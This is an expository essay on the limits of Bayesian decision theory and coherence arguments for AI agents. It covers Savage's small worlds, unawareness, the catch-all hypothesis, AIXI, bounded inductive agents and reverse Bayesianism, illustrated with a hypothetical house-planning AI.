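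The economist Ken Binmore thinks Bayesian decision theory, which is Savage's theory plus the rule for updating probabilities on evidence, is a good tool for small worlds, but that economists are wrong to treat it as the only rational way to decide anything. In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Binmore (2017) compares them to people who apply Euclid's geometry to the whole surface of the earth. The angles of a small triangle on the ground add up to almost exactly 180 degrees, but those of a very large one add up to much more. Binmore reads Savage as calling it "utterly ridiculous" to use the theory outside a small world. That is somewhat stronger than what Savage wrote, which was about planning a whole life in advance.

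Binmore argues that an agent needs a reason to give up accuracy for consistency. Physicists, for example, use both quantum theory and relativity, even though the two are inconsistent where they overlap, because each predicts accurately in its own domain. In Binmore's reading of Savage, the reason comes from how a careful person, Alice, arrives at her probabilities. She asks herself what she would believe after each possible course of events. Her first answers will probably conflict, so she adjusts them until they fit together, giving more weight to the ones she trusts more. A single set of starting probabilities, called a prior, then summarizes all her answers, and updating by Bayes' rule just saves her from remembering them.

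If Alice has done all this, her consistency is a sign that she has used everything she knows. But an agent can also become consistent by picking any prior at all, and its consistency is then uninformative. This is a problem for the coherence argument because the argument relies on pressure to avoid losses from inconsistency, and that pressure could produce either kind of agent.

Alice can finish the process only if she considers all the possible evidence beforehand. In science, Binmore says, nobody can guess which states people will later think they should have considered. Nobody would blame Newton for not considering that a photon might be in two places at once. When something happens that Alice has not thought through, she would be foolish not to think again, and she may reverse her view of which of two events is more likely.

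For such cases, Binmore proposes giving each event a lower and an upper probability. If an urn has 10 red balls and 20 others that are black or white in an unknown proportion, the probability of drawing white is between 0 and 2/3. Alice would evaluate bets on white using an average of the two bounds. Binmore treats events that Alice had not thought of in the same way, taking the bounds from her old probabilities. He acknowledges that the resulting theory is quite far from expected utility theory.

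### Neither necessary nor sufficient

Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler argue in *Rationality of Belief* (2004) that satisfying Savage's axioms is neither necessary nor sufficient for rationality. The claim that it is not sufficient is easier to defend. As they point out in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* (2009), someone who starts out certain that smoking is harmless can satisfy every axiom and stay certain whatever the evidence. Similarly, a person can follow the moral principle of treating equals equally by being equally cruel to everyone.

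To argue that the axioms are not necessary, Gilboa and colleagues imagine that you see a poster for a talk called "Cydophines and Abordites". You don't know whether the words refer to enzymes, ancient grammar or something in algebra. Savage's axioms imply that you have an exact probability that all cydophines are abordites. You could say 50 percent, but then you would have to decide whether to say the same about semi-cydophines and super-abordites. Gilboa and colleagues think it is more rational to admit that you have no idea than to pick a number and act on it.

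A health official must decide whether to add a vaccine to the standard package for newborn babies. The vaccine prevents deaths from a virus but causes some deaths itself, and nobody knows the probabilities. Gilboa and colleagues describe two common ways to decide without inventing probabilities. The official can keep to a default unless there is good reason to depart from it, which amounts to having incomplete preferences. Or the official can choose the option with the least bad worst case, which violates the sure-thing principle. In their view, neither method is perfectly rational, but choosing on the basis of made-up probabilities isn't either. They think some situations have no perfectly rational choice.

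An economist might point out that the official has to do something, and that whatever the official does will fit some probability. But this does not help anyone predict the decision, since a coherent official might vaccinate the babies or not, depending on which probability the official happened to choose. It also does not show that the official would gain anything by becoming coherent. An official who always looks at the worst case may be open to some money pump. Using a made-up probability would remove that risk, but it could also lead the official to get the decision about the babies badly wrong. In a small world with good evidence, becoming coherent does not carry this danger, so the case for it is much stronger there.

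Gilboa and colleagues also argue that the axioms are less compelling when the states do not arise naturally from the problem. Suppose you can start a business in one of two industries, and each business would either succeed or fail. A state has to specify how both would turn out, so there are four states. You will never find out which one is actual, because you will start only one business. Savage's axioms require you to rank all 16 ways of assigning success or failure to the four states, including an option that succeeds if exactly one of the two businesses would succeed. Only two of the 16 options are available to you. The more possibilities you include in the states, the more of these imaginary options you have to rank.

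### Doing without a list of worlds

The best reply on behalf of expected utility theory is that Savage's framework is not the only one. In the 1960s Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker developed a version in which the agent assigns probabilities and utilities directly to propositions, such as "it will rain" or "I will take the umbrella". The central rule is that if X and Y cannot both be true, then

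U(X or Y) = [P(X)U(X) + P(Y)U(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)].

The utility of a disjunction is the average of the utilities of its parts, weighted by their probabilities. The agent can apply this rule at any level of detail. There need not be any fully detailed propositions, because the agent may be able to divide every proposition further.

*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* recommends this framework for agents that are part of the world they reason about. Unlike Savage's theory, it does not require preferences over acts that nobody could perform. The agent needs to rank only propositions that it can entertain and considers possible, which can include propositions about its own actions.

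The AI researcher Abram Demski uses the same framework in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020) to argue against the view that a rational agent has a utility function that computes a number from a complete physical description of the universe. Suppose an agent gets 10 if it ever presses a certain button and −10 if it never does. To compute the utility of a universe in which it never presses the button, it would have to check infinitely many days. But it can assign a probability to pressing the button at some point, and lower that probability each day it doesn't press it. Likewise, an agent can care about tables and chairs without first defining them in terms of quarks.

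This reply deals with part of the problem. In the numerical example, let G be the good state, G₁ the part of it with utility 10 and G₂ the part with utility −10. An agent that has all three propositions in mind must give G a utility of −4, so it will prefer B whether it thinks in terms of G or of its parts. It doesn't have to consider the parts every time. A conservationist who knows that introduced species often cause trouble could give "the moth eats the cactus" a lower utility without being able to say what the trouble would be. This is an advantage over a theory that requires every state to be specified, although her caution would come from experience and not from the axioms.

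Suppose that G₂ has never occurred to the agent. It gives G a utility of 10, prefers A, and satisfies all of Jeffrey and Bolker's axioms, because the averaging rule applies only to propositions the agent is aware of. If G₂ then occurs to it, its new utilities must satisfy the rule, but the rule does not determine which ones should change. The agent could lower the utility of G to −4. It could also keep G at 10 and raise the utility of G₁ to about 57, since 0.3 × 57 + 0.7 × (−10) is roughly 10. Raising G₁ would be absurd if the agent had good reason to value it at 10, but it is just as coherent as lowering G.

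The problem remains when the missing proposition is not part of anything the agent has considered. Steele and Stefánsson's conservationist, for example, also overlooks the option of a targeted chemical. The framework leaves out both what the agent is certain won't happen and what it has never thought of, so it treats the two alike. But an agent that has ruled out a possibility for good reason can safely ignore it, while one that may have missed something has a reason to search further or keep its options open. Economists and philosophers have built formal models of unawareness to represent this difference.

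A reviewer of Demski's post agreed that a theory of utility should not depend on one fixed description of physics, but thought the framework offered at most a hint of a solution. A full solution would have to specify what language the agent builds its propositions in and how it updates their utilities as it learns. The standard version of the framework assumes complete preferences, so an agent without an opinion about cydophines violates its axioms too. Jeffrey and Bolker show that an agent can maximize expected utility without a final list of worlds, but not that it will do well with the propositions it happens to have.

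### Does expected utility theory confine AI to small worlds?

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making* (2023), a discussion paper from the IZA Institute of Labor Economics, the economist Wim Naudé uses Savage's restriction to argue for worrying less about AI. He claims that using expected utility theory confines AI systems to small worlds. Existing systems such as chatbots and search engines have narrow tasks, he argues, and unlike humans they cannot deal with problems as they arise. Concerns about alignment, meaning whether AI systems do what they are supposed to do without causing harm, may therefore be somewhat less urgent. He suggests that "safety issues" would be a better name for the problems that remain.

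The factual part of this argument describes the AI of 2023 and is now outdated. People now give general-purpose AI agents long, open-ended tasks for which nobody has listed the states in advance, and even in 2023 a chatbot had to respond to whatever its users typed.

The inference was doubtful from the start. Savage and Binmore were discussing where it is reasonable to rely on the theory, but people can still use a system built on it elsewhere. Naudé himself cites a study of simulated agents that learned how much to save while they were poor. When the researcher moved them to a wealthy environment, they kept saving without asking for help, but their decisions were no longer the best ones.

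A system that maximizes expected utility over too short a list is also close to what worries people about alignment. Naudé quotes the AI researcher Jessica Taylor's remark that humans care about many features of the world that are hard to capture in a simple utility function. A maximizer whose description leaves out some of those features has no reason to protect them, and it may do more damage the better it maximizes.

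Naudé's argument supports the more modest conclusion that the case for expecting an AI to be coherent is strongest where its designers can list the possible states and check its probabilities against good evidence, as with a chess program or a system that manages warehouse stock. The case is weaker for an AI that runs a company or does scientific research, and those are the systems whose goals people worry about most.

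## Unawareness, and whether a capable AI would have it

An AI that runs a company or does scientific research will meet possibilities that its designers never listed, though it may think of them itself. Unawareness means not having a possibility in mind, as opposed to thinking it unlikely. Schipper (2014), in *Unawareness*, describes it as a lack of conception, not a lack of information. Under Steele and Stefánsson's practical test, an agent is aware of a possibility if it could take that possibility into account in the decision at hand without gathering more evidence or reflecting further.

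By this test, you can be unaware of something you understand. Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, distinguish attending to a possibility from having the concepts needed to think of it. In a Sherlock Holmes story, Inspector Gregory overlooks that a dog did nothing in the night, but he understands the point when Holmes mentions it. Before the late nineteenth century, however, nobody could have considered electrons, because nobody had the concept. More time to think will often remove the inspector's kind of unawareness, but removing the other kind requires a new idea.

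### A rule about driveways

Suppose an AI planning a house puts the driveway on the east side of the lot, where city regulations forbid one. The economist Oliver Hart failed to foresee this problem with his own house, and *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) uses it as an example of unawareness. Calling the planning office beforehand would cost, say, $50, and moving the driveway later would cost $20,000, but an AI that is unaware of the possible ban won't call.

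An AI that thinks a ban unlikely may well call. If its credence in a ban is 1 percent, it expects to lose $200 by not calling, so calling leaves it $50 better off on average. If its credence is 0.1 percent, it expects to lose only $20 and doesn't call. The unaware AI doesn't call either, but its calculation doesn't include the ban at all.

It is harder to tell unawareness from a credence of zero. An AI that has considered a ban and is certain there isn't one won't call either, but it will bet that the driveway is legal. You can't offer the unaware AI that bet without making it aware that a ban is possible. Someone who only watches the two systems plan may therefore see no difference.

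Under ambiguity, in Schipper's sense, the agent has all the relevant possibilities in mind but struggles to give them probabilities. For example, the AI may know that the city council is about to rewrite the regulations but have no idea what it will decide. It might then wait, or choose a driveway that any likely rule would permit, while the unaware AI has no reason to do either.

Unawareness can produce ambiguity when agents with different concepts talk to each other. In *Do You Know What I Mean?*, Guerdjikova, Piermont and Quiggin (2026) imagine one agent that thinks about oil prices in steps of $10 and another that thinks in steps of 100 yuan, or $15. The second reports a price between 500 and 700 yuan, which is $75 to $105. The first agent can't express that range exactly. Its closest options are $80 to $100, which is too narrow, and $70 to $110, which is too wide, so it assigns the report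 a range of probabilities instead of a single one.

A misspecified model gets the world wrong, and it can do so without leaving out any possibility. Suppose the AI believes that the builder turns up only if it calls him every morning. It calls every morning and he always turns up. The AI can conceive of the builder coming without a call, but because it never skips a call, it never gets the evidence that would correct its belief. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, describe a tribe with the same problem, whose members pray before dawn every day to make the sun rise. In their other example, a colonial governor in India pays a bounty for dead cobras, and people start breeding cobras to collect it. We can read the governor as unaware that anyone might do this, in which case his unawareness made his model wrong.

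Finally, an agent can have every relevant fact and still fail to see what follows from them. The AI may have the width of the lot, the width of the house and the city's rules on file without having worked out that no legal driveway fits. With thousands of such constraints, it might not have time to check them all. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) gives a purer case, in which an agent chooses between 0.6 for certain and a payment equal to the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π. The agent knows the digit is 0 or 1, and the definition of π determines which, but no realistic computer could calculate it.

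An agent in this position can state the question, so it can give the answer a probability. Levine describes one method, logical induction, which assigns prices to mathematical statements as if they were shares. The prices must be good enough that no trader with limited computing time and bounded risk can make unlimited profits from them. An agent that has never thought of the question cannot give its answer a probability. The two problems can also occur together. *Unawareness of Theorems* studies otherwise rational agents that make mistakes because they are unaware of a theorem.

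### Why one set of states is not enough

Economists usually represent an agent's knowledge with a single set of states, Ω. An event is a set of states, such as all those in which the city bans the driveway. K(E) is the set of states in which the agent knows that event E has occurred, U(E) is the set in which it is unaware of E, and ¬ stands for "not". Dekel and colleagues make three assumptions about unawareness:

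1. Plausibility: U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K¬K(E). An agent that is unaware of E does not know E, and does not know that it does not know E.
2. KU introspection: KU(E) = ∅. An agent never knows that it is unaware of E in particular.
3. AU introspection: U(E) ⊆ UU(E). An agent that is unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of E.

They then add necessitation, K(Ω) = Ω, which means that the agent always knows whatever is true in every state. The four assumptions together leave no room for unawareness:

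U(E) ⊆ UU(E) ⊆ ¬K¬KU(E) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅.

The first step uses AU introspection, and the second applies plausibility to the event U(E). By KU introspection, KU(E) is empty, so ¬KU(E) equals Ω. By necessitation, the agent knows Ω in every state, so there is no state in which it is unaware of E.

Weaker assumptions about knowledge don't help much. Monotonicity says that if E implies F, an agent that knows E also knows F. If we replace necessitation with monotonicity, an agent that is unaware of even one thing knows nothing. If we instead require only that an agent know the obvious tautologies about whatever it is aware of, an agent that is unaware of one thing is unaware of everything and knows nothing.

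In the house example, the AI knows that the timber will either arrive on time or not. This is true in every state, so the model represents it as Ω. "The city bans the driveway or it doesn't" is also true in every state, so it is also represented as Ω, and the AI counts as knowing it. Dekel and colleagues trace the result to two features of standard models: every proposition is either true or false in every state, and whether the agent knows a proposition depends only on the set of states in which it is true.

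Most ways round the theorem drop one of these features. Dekel and colleagues suggest adding subjective states, which describe the world as the agent sees it and in which some propositions are neither true nor false. *Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) allows for unawareness among several agents by using a more general model with many state spaces, some richer than others. In the house example, the richest space has four states, because the timber can arrive on time or late and the driveway can be legal or illegal. The AI reasons in a poorer space with two states, one where the timber is on time and one where it is late. That space can't express the driveway ban, so the ban is neither true nor false there.

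An older approach, which Schipper credits to Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern, keeps a single set of states but adds a list, for each state, of the sentences the agent is aware of. The agent explicitly knows something only if it is on the list. Schipper finds the remaining, implicit knowledge hard to interpret, because it is like saying that Newton knew the theory of relativity but wasn't aware of it. Rathke's *On the state-space model of unawareness* (2023) keeps the standard model but revises necessitation.

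Fritz and Lederman deny that the theorem rules out standard models. Dekel and colleagues impose their three axioms at every state, including states included only to describe what the agent thinks possible. If the axioms need to hold only at states that represent real situations, a single set of states does allow unawareness.

Fritz and Lederman then prove a different impossibility result that avoids this objection. Suppose an agent aware of "not p" is aware of p, and an agent aware of "p and q" is aware of each. If the agent is aware of any event E, it is aware of Ω, because E is the same event as E ∩ Ω. Ω is the complement of ∅, so the agent is also aware of ∅. But ∅ is the same event as ∅ ∩ F for any event F, so the agent is aware of every event. Fritz and Lederman respond that some important kinds of awareness don't satisfy the assumption about "and".

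Whoever is right about the standard model, a theorist describing an unaware agent has to distinguish the possibilities the theorist is aware of from those the agent is aware of. The agent calculates expected utility over only the possibilities it is aware of, so by its own calculation, the AI saves $50 by never calling the planning office.

### Knowing that something is missing

Under KU introspection, the AI can't know that it is unaware of the driveway ban, but it can know that it is probably unaware of something. Suppose it has managed forty houses, and eight of them had a problem that wasn't on any of its lists. It can predict more surprises without knowing what they will be, so it keeps money in reserve and puts off decisions that are hard to reverse. An AI that doesn't realize it may be unaware of something assumes its list is complete and does neither.

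Steele and Stefánsson think that people learn to recognize when they are likely to have missed something. One example is solar radiation management, a proposal to reduce climate change by reflecting sunlight. Even its proponents admit that science cannot currently predict the effects of using it worldwide.

The AI can include this suspicion in an expected utility calculation by adding what philosophers call the catch-all, the proposition that something it has not thought of is the case. The list of states is then formally complete, and the AI can satisfy the axioms, but it needs a probability and a utility for the catch-all.

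De Canson's *The Nature of Awareness Growth* collects other philosophers' doubts about assigning a probability to the catch-all, the hypothesis that "something else" is true. Richard Bradley asks on what basis we could set this probability, given that we know nothing about the possibilities involved. Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn point out that the catch-all does not come from any scientific theory, so we lack the usual grounds for choosing a starting probability. The lack of a theory also makes updating difficult, because Bayes' rule needs the probability of the evidence if the catch-all is true, and "something else" doesn't predict any particular evidence.

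The utility can matter just as much. Suppose the AI can use a new design, worth 100 if nothing unforeseen happens, or a standard one, worth 95. It gives the catch-all a probability of 0.1 with the new design and 0.02 with the standard one. If u is the utility of an unforeseen event, then

EU(new) = 0.9 × 100 + 0.1u = 90 + 0.1u

EU(standard) = 0.98 × 95 + 0.02u = 93.1 + 0.02u.

The new design is better if u is above 38.75 and worse if it is below. The AI has to choose u without knowing what the event would be.

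A track record helps the AI estimate both numbers. Eight surprises in forty houses suggest a probability of about 20 percent, and the AI can average what they cost. But forty ordinary houses may not include a rare disaster, and they provide little evidence about the first building of a new kind, so the AI has the least evidence about the catch-all when it does something unprecedented.

De Canson argues that none of this is a reason to give up orthodox Bayesianism, and treats new awareness as a finer division of a space that already contained every possibility. But even if the catch-all is a legitimate proposition, the axioms permit almost any probability for it. So, as with the health official's decision about the vaccine, knowing that the AI is coherent doesn't help us predict which design it will choose. Wenmackers and Romeijn would give the catch-all an indefinite probability or none,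 in which case the AI may have no single expected utility for either design.

### An agent that considers every program

An ideal agent might not need a catch-all. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a method of prediction that takes every computable environment as a hypothesis, and in 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter extended it to an agent that also acts, called AIXI. The agent's beliefs are a weighted sum of the predictions of all these hypotheses:

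ξ(history) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × ν(history), summed over every hypothesis ν.

K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes ν, so simpler hypotheses get more weight. A hypothesis whose shortest program is 10 bits long gets a weight of about one in a thousand, and one whose shortest program is 20 bits long gets about one in a million. AIXI chooses the course of action with the highest expected total reward under ξ.

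If the world is computable, AIXI is aware of every possibility in it. Even if AIXI has no concept of a city regulation, some of its programs output a letter refusing permission for the driveway, and those programs have some weight from the start. If the letter arrives, they gain weight and programs that predicted something else lose it, without AIXI having to add a hypothesis. On this view, unawareness comes only from limited computing power, and we should expect it to fade as AI becomes more capable. Language models already have most of the concepts that people have written about, including driveway regulations.

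This seriously challenges the idea that unawareness matters for advanced AI, but the challenge has limits. Most obviously, AIXI is uncomputable. Any real system has to leave out some programs or stop running them early, and those may include the one that would have predicted the letter.

AIXI is also separate from its environment, except that it receives observations and sends out actions, whereas a real AI is part of the world it reasons about. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) lists the question of which environments such an embedded agent should consider, and how it should weight them, as an open problem. AIXI's hypotheses are all computable and AIXI isn't, so none of them exactly describes a world with AIXI in it. A computable agent has a related problem, because it is smaller than the world it is in and can't store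 a complete model of that world. For instance, the house-planning AI's orders may raise the price of timber, and the suppliers may be using AIs of the same size to predict its orders.

When the true environment is not among an agent's hypotheses, its learning problem is non-realizable. The usual guarantee that a Bayesian agent will learn to predict well assumes that the agent gives the truth a nonzero prior probability. Otherwise, the agent may become confident in whichever wrong hypothesis fits best. A learning problem can be non-realizable without unawareness, for example if the AI uses a weather model that it knows to be a simplification. But if something the agent is unaware of affects what it will observe, its hypotheses will usually leave out the truth.

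A more capable AI will probably be aware of more of the possibilities that we could name. But it will also take on bigger projects, use technologies that nobody has used before, and deal with other AIs as complex as itself. So it is unclear whether its list of possibilities will be any closer to complete for the tasks it takes on.

### Hypotheses that stop predicting

Even AIXI has something like a catch-all. Some of its programs predict the beginning of a history and then stop producing output, and no algorithm can filter them all out. The probabilities of the possible next observations can therefore add up to less than 1. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, ask what the agent should do about the missing probability.

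Suppose the AI is considering whether to apply for a driveway permit. If it applies, its beliefs give a probability of 0.5 to approval and 0.3 to refusal, and 0.2 is missing. Approval is worth 10 and refusal is worth 2. There are several ways to calculate the value of applying:

- The missing 0.2 could be the chance that the agent's interaction with the world ends, which researchers call death. The agent then needs a utility for a history that stops there. If it is 0, applying is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 5.6.
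- The missing 0.2 could represent complete ignorance about what comes next. The agent could then divide it between approval and refusal in any way, so applying is worth anything from 6 to 7.6. Wyeth and Hutter study a pessimistic rule that takes the lowest value, 6.
- The agent could ignore the programs that have stopped and scale up the remaining probabilities until they add to 1. Applying is then worth 7.

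If the AI can instead put the driveway somewhere safe, for a value of 6.5, it should apply under the third method but not under the first method or the pessimistic rule.

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. They also admit that ignorance does not by itself justify pessimism. The pessimistic rule is in one respect easier to compute, and it gives the same values as standard AIXI if the lowest possible reward is zero. An agent that follows it can also be described as maximizing expected utility, using a utility function defined on histories that stop early. Coherence therefore doesn't determine how an agent should treat what its hypotheses leave out, even if the agent has unlimited computing power.

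### Searching for actions

Real agents can look for possibilities they are unaware of. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2014) models this with a Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that acts step by step. The model consists of states, actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the rewards along the way. In the paper, the agent doesn't know all of its actions, but it has an extra "explore" action, which has some chance of revealing a new one.

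Let D(j, t) be the probability that the agent discovers an action on its t-th exploration, if j actions remain to be found and the first t − 1 explorations failed. Halpern and colleagues prove that the agent can learn to act near-optimally if

D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + D(1, 3) + … = ∞.

An agent acts near-optimally if its average reward eventually gets as close as we like to the best achievable, with probability as close to 1 as we like. If the sum is finite and no single exploration is certain to succeed, no algorithm can guarantee this when the agent is unaware of actions that would improve its reward.

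Suppose the house-planning AI is missing one action, a better building method. If D(1, t) = 1/(t+1)², the probability that it still hasn't found the method after t explorations is

(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9) … (1 − 1/(t+1)²) = (t+2)/(2(t+1)),

which is always more than 1/2. The AI will probably never find the method, however long it searches, even if it knows that exactly one method is missing and how much it is worth. If D(1, t) = 1/(t+1) instead, the probability of failure after t explorations is 1/(t+1), which falls to 1 percent after 99. In both cases each new exploration is less likely to succeed than the last, but in the second case the decline is slow enough for the AI to succeed eventually.

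The sum also determines how long learning takes. The agent can learn in polynomial time if the sum grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of explorations, but may need exponential time if it grows only as fast as the logarithm of that logarithm.

After each failed attempt, the chance of discovery may stay the same, rise or fall, depending on the search. An AI that tries entries at random from a finite catalog of building methods has a constant chance of success, so the sum is infinite. Someone looking for the power button on a phone has a rising chance, because each failure leaves fewer places to look. A mathematician looking for a proof has a falling chance, because each failure is some evidence that no proof exists. Inventing a building method is probably more like looking for a proof.

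The model covers only agents that know they may be missing actions, since an agent that doesn't know this has no reason to explore. The agent must also start with the discovery probabilities, which are as hard to set as the probability of the catch-all. Halpern and colleagues think unknown states cause no major problems, because an agent that arrives in a new state can use standard methods to decide what to do. This is reasonable for a video game, one of their examples, but the house-planning AI may discover the ban only after it has had the driveway built.

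### Learning whose promises to trust

Oesterheld and colleagues drop the assumption that an agent can work out everything its beliefs imply. Their agent faces an endless series of decisions. For each one, it chooses from a finite set of options, estimates the reward and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It compares its estimates with a class of hypotheses, which are rules that each recommend an option for every decision and promise a particular reward for choosing it.

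An agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions. First, it must not overestimate its rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis infinitely often predicts a higher reward than the agent does, the agent must have evidence against it. This means the agent must keep testing the hypothesis by following its recommendations, and the total amount by which the rewards in those tests fall short of the hypothesis's predictions must grow without limit.

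For example, suppose that in every decision one option is certain to pay a known amount, which may differ between decisions. Consider the hypothesis that recommends this option and promises exactly that amount. Because the option always pays what was promised, the agent can estimate less than the promise only finitely often. After that, its estimates are at least as high as the certain payment. Since it doesn't overestimate on average, its average reward must in the long run be at least as high too. The agent therefore avoids Dutch books in the limit. It also learns to value a random lottery at its average payoff, and to treat distant digits of π as coin tosses if it can't predict them better than chance.

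A computer can run such an agent using an auction. Each hypothesis has an account and bids by promising a reward, which can't exceed its balance. The agent follows the highest bidder, then subtracts the promised reward from that hypothesis's account and adds the actual reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, so that even one with a bad record gets tested again. The agent always needs somewhat more computing time than the hypotheses it considers, so if they include every hypothesis computable within a certain time limit, the agent itself is not computable within that limit.

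The agent can even handle a problem that refers to itself. Suppose one option pays 1/2, and the other pays 1 if the agent's own program chooses the first option and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that knew every logical fact would know which option it would choose, and would then have a reason to choose the other one, which is a contradiction. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns that choosing the second option never pays, and takes the 1/2 almost every time.

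These results support a weak version of the coherence argument. An agent with limited computing power can learn to avoid certain losses even if none of its hypotheses describes the true environment, and Oesterheld and colleagues do not assume that it maximizes expected utility. But the agent sees all its options at each step, so the theory doesn't cover actions it has never thought of. The theory also covers only the reward from the current decision, not the effects on later ones. The guarantees are about averages over an endless series of decisions, so an AI that plans houses could satisfy them and still lose money on the first thousand houses.

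## How beliefs change when new possibilities come to mind

The house-planning AI has ordered timber. Its credence is 0.6 that the timber will arrive on time (X) and 0.4 that it will arrive late (Y). Then it occurs to the AI that the supplier could go bankrupt and never deliver (Z). What should its credences be now?

The usual Bayesian rule for changing beliefs, conditionalization, doesn't provide an answer. It requires an agent that learns E to set its new credence in any proposition A to its old credence in A given E:

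new Cr(A) = Cr(A and E) / Cr(E).

The AI's credences in X and Y add up to 1, which leaves nothing for Z. If it gives Z a credence of 0, no evidence can raise that credence. "Z and E" can't be more probable than Z, so Cr(Z and E) is also 0, and the AI's credence in Z after learning E, which is Cr(Z and E) divided by Cr(E), is still 0. The AI could read the supplier's bankruptcy notice and still be certain that the timber was coming. *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that* (Romanovskiy 2022) points out that physicists in this position would have given general relativity a credence of 0 when Einstein proposed it, and no observation could have changed their minds.

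### Keeping the ratios

The economists Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed a rule for such cases: awareness growth should leave the probability ratios of old possibilities unchanged. If the AI gives Z a credence of 0.2, it has 0.8 left, which it divides between X and Y in the old proportions:

new Cr(X) = 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48

new Cr(Y) = 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32.

The ratio is still 3 to 2. The rule is ordinary updating in reverse. If the AI later learns that Z is false, conditionalization returns its probabilities from 0.48 and 0.32 to 0.6 and 0.4.

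Karni and Vierø derive the rule from axioms about preferences. They construct states from acts and consequences, so that a state specifies what each act would lead to. Two acts with two possible consequences make four states, and discovering a third consequence raises the number to nine. At every level of awareness, the agent's preferences must be complete and transitive and satisfy continuity and independence. The agent must also rank prizes in the same way whatever state it would receive them in, and it can't be indifferent between all acts. These conditions make it an expected utility maximizer both before and after its awareness grows. Two more axioms connect its old preferences to its new ones:

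- Invariant risk preferences: the agent ranks lotteries over the old consequences as it did before.
- Awareness consistency: if two acts have the same consequences in all the new states, the agent ranks them as it did when it was unaware of those states.

The awareness consistency axiom keeps the ratios fixed. Before the AI thinks of Z, it is indifferent between a bet that yields 2 units of utility if X is true and one that yields 3 if Y is true, since 0.6 × 2 = 0.4 × 3. Neither bet yields anything if Z is true, so the axiom requires the AI to stay indifferent after it thinks of Z. That is possible only if X is still 1.5 times as probable as Y.

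The rule also applies when an agent learns that an act can have a consequence it had ruled out. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, not realizing that the mosquitoes that carry yellow fever were breeding in the bowls. To take this into account, they would have had to raise the probability that the bowls could help spread yellow fever from zero.

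The rule does not determine how much probability Z should get. Credences of 0.594, 0.396 and 0.01 keep the ratio at 3 to 2, and so do 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesianism doesn't determine an agent's prior either. That is true, but an agent with a complete list of possibilities chooses a prior only once, while an agent whose awareness keeps growing has to make a similar choice each time it becomes aware of a new possibility.

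Assuming that the results of different acts are independent can fill part of the gap. Suppose the AI is certain that a sealant will hold, and has a credence of 0.6 that a paint will last and 0.4 that it will peel. It then discovers that the sealant could crack, and gives this a probability of 0.2. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, show that under independence, the 0.2 determines the other probabilities. The probability that the sealant holds and the paint lasts is 0.48, and the probability that it holds and the paint peels is 0.32. The probability that the sealant cracks and the paint lasts is 0.12, and the probability that it cracks and the paint peels is 0.08. But the AI still needs a way to arrive at the 0.2, and results are often not independent. In one of their examples, the chance of catching HIV from a shared needle and the chance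 of catching it from unprotected sex both depend on how common the virus is.

### The singer and the coin

Adding Z is an expansion because Z is incompatible with everything the AI had considered. The AI could instead refine an old possibility by dividing "late" into "late by days" and "late by weeks". The philosopher Richard Bradley argues that dividing a proposition gives an agent no reason to change its credence in that proposition. "Late" therefore keeps its credence of 0.4, split between the two parts. Since this also preserves the ratios between the old credences, a single rule seems to cover both expansion and refinement.

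But a new possibility can be an expansion relative to some old propositions and a refinement relative to others. Mahtani's *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes* (2021) uses two such cases to argue against the rule.

In the first example, you are staying in a flat that Bob shares with his landlord, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You have a credence of 0.5 that it is the landlord and 0.5 that it is Bob. Bob is the only tenant you have thought of, so your credence that the singer is a tenant is also 0.5. Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant. If your credences in "Bob" and "a tenant" stay in a ratio of 1 to 1, your credence that the singer is the other tenant must be 0.

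Restricting the rule to propositions that exclude each other doesn't help. "The landlord" and "a tenant" exclude each other and together cover every possibility, so both stay at 0.5. "The landlord" and "Bob" also exclude each other, so Bob stays at 0.5 too, which still leaves the other tenant with zero probability. The natural response is to keep the landlord and Bob equally likely and become more confident that the singer is a tenant.

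In the second case, someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin. You believe that the tails side always shows a lion, so you have a credence of 0.5 in each of heads, tails and seeing the lion. Then you become aware that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. This time you should keep heads and tails equally likely and lower your credence in the lion. If the new possibility gets 0.2 in each case, the credences are as follows.

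| | Landlord / heads | Bob / lion | Other tenant / Stonehenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either case, before | 0.5 | 0.5 | not considered |
| Singer, after | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Coin, after | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The two cases start with the same credences and the same logical relations between propositions. A rule that uses only these must treat both cases alike, so it will get at least one wrong.

### Restricting the rule

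Steele and Stefánsson give a different kind of counterexample, in which the new possibility is evidence about the old ones. Suppose you see your partner go into your best friend's house after telling you she had to work late. You conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that the two are planning your surprise party, and an affair now seems less likely relative to their just being good friends. Refinements can have the same effect. Suppose you are wondering whether a foreign film is a thriller or a comedy, and it occurs to you that the language could be easy or hard. You expect the cinema's owner to choose something easy, and you associate easy language with thrillers, so a thriller now seems more likely.

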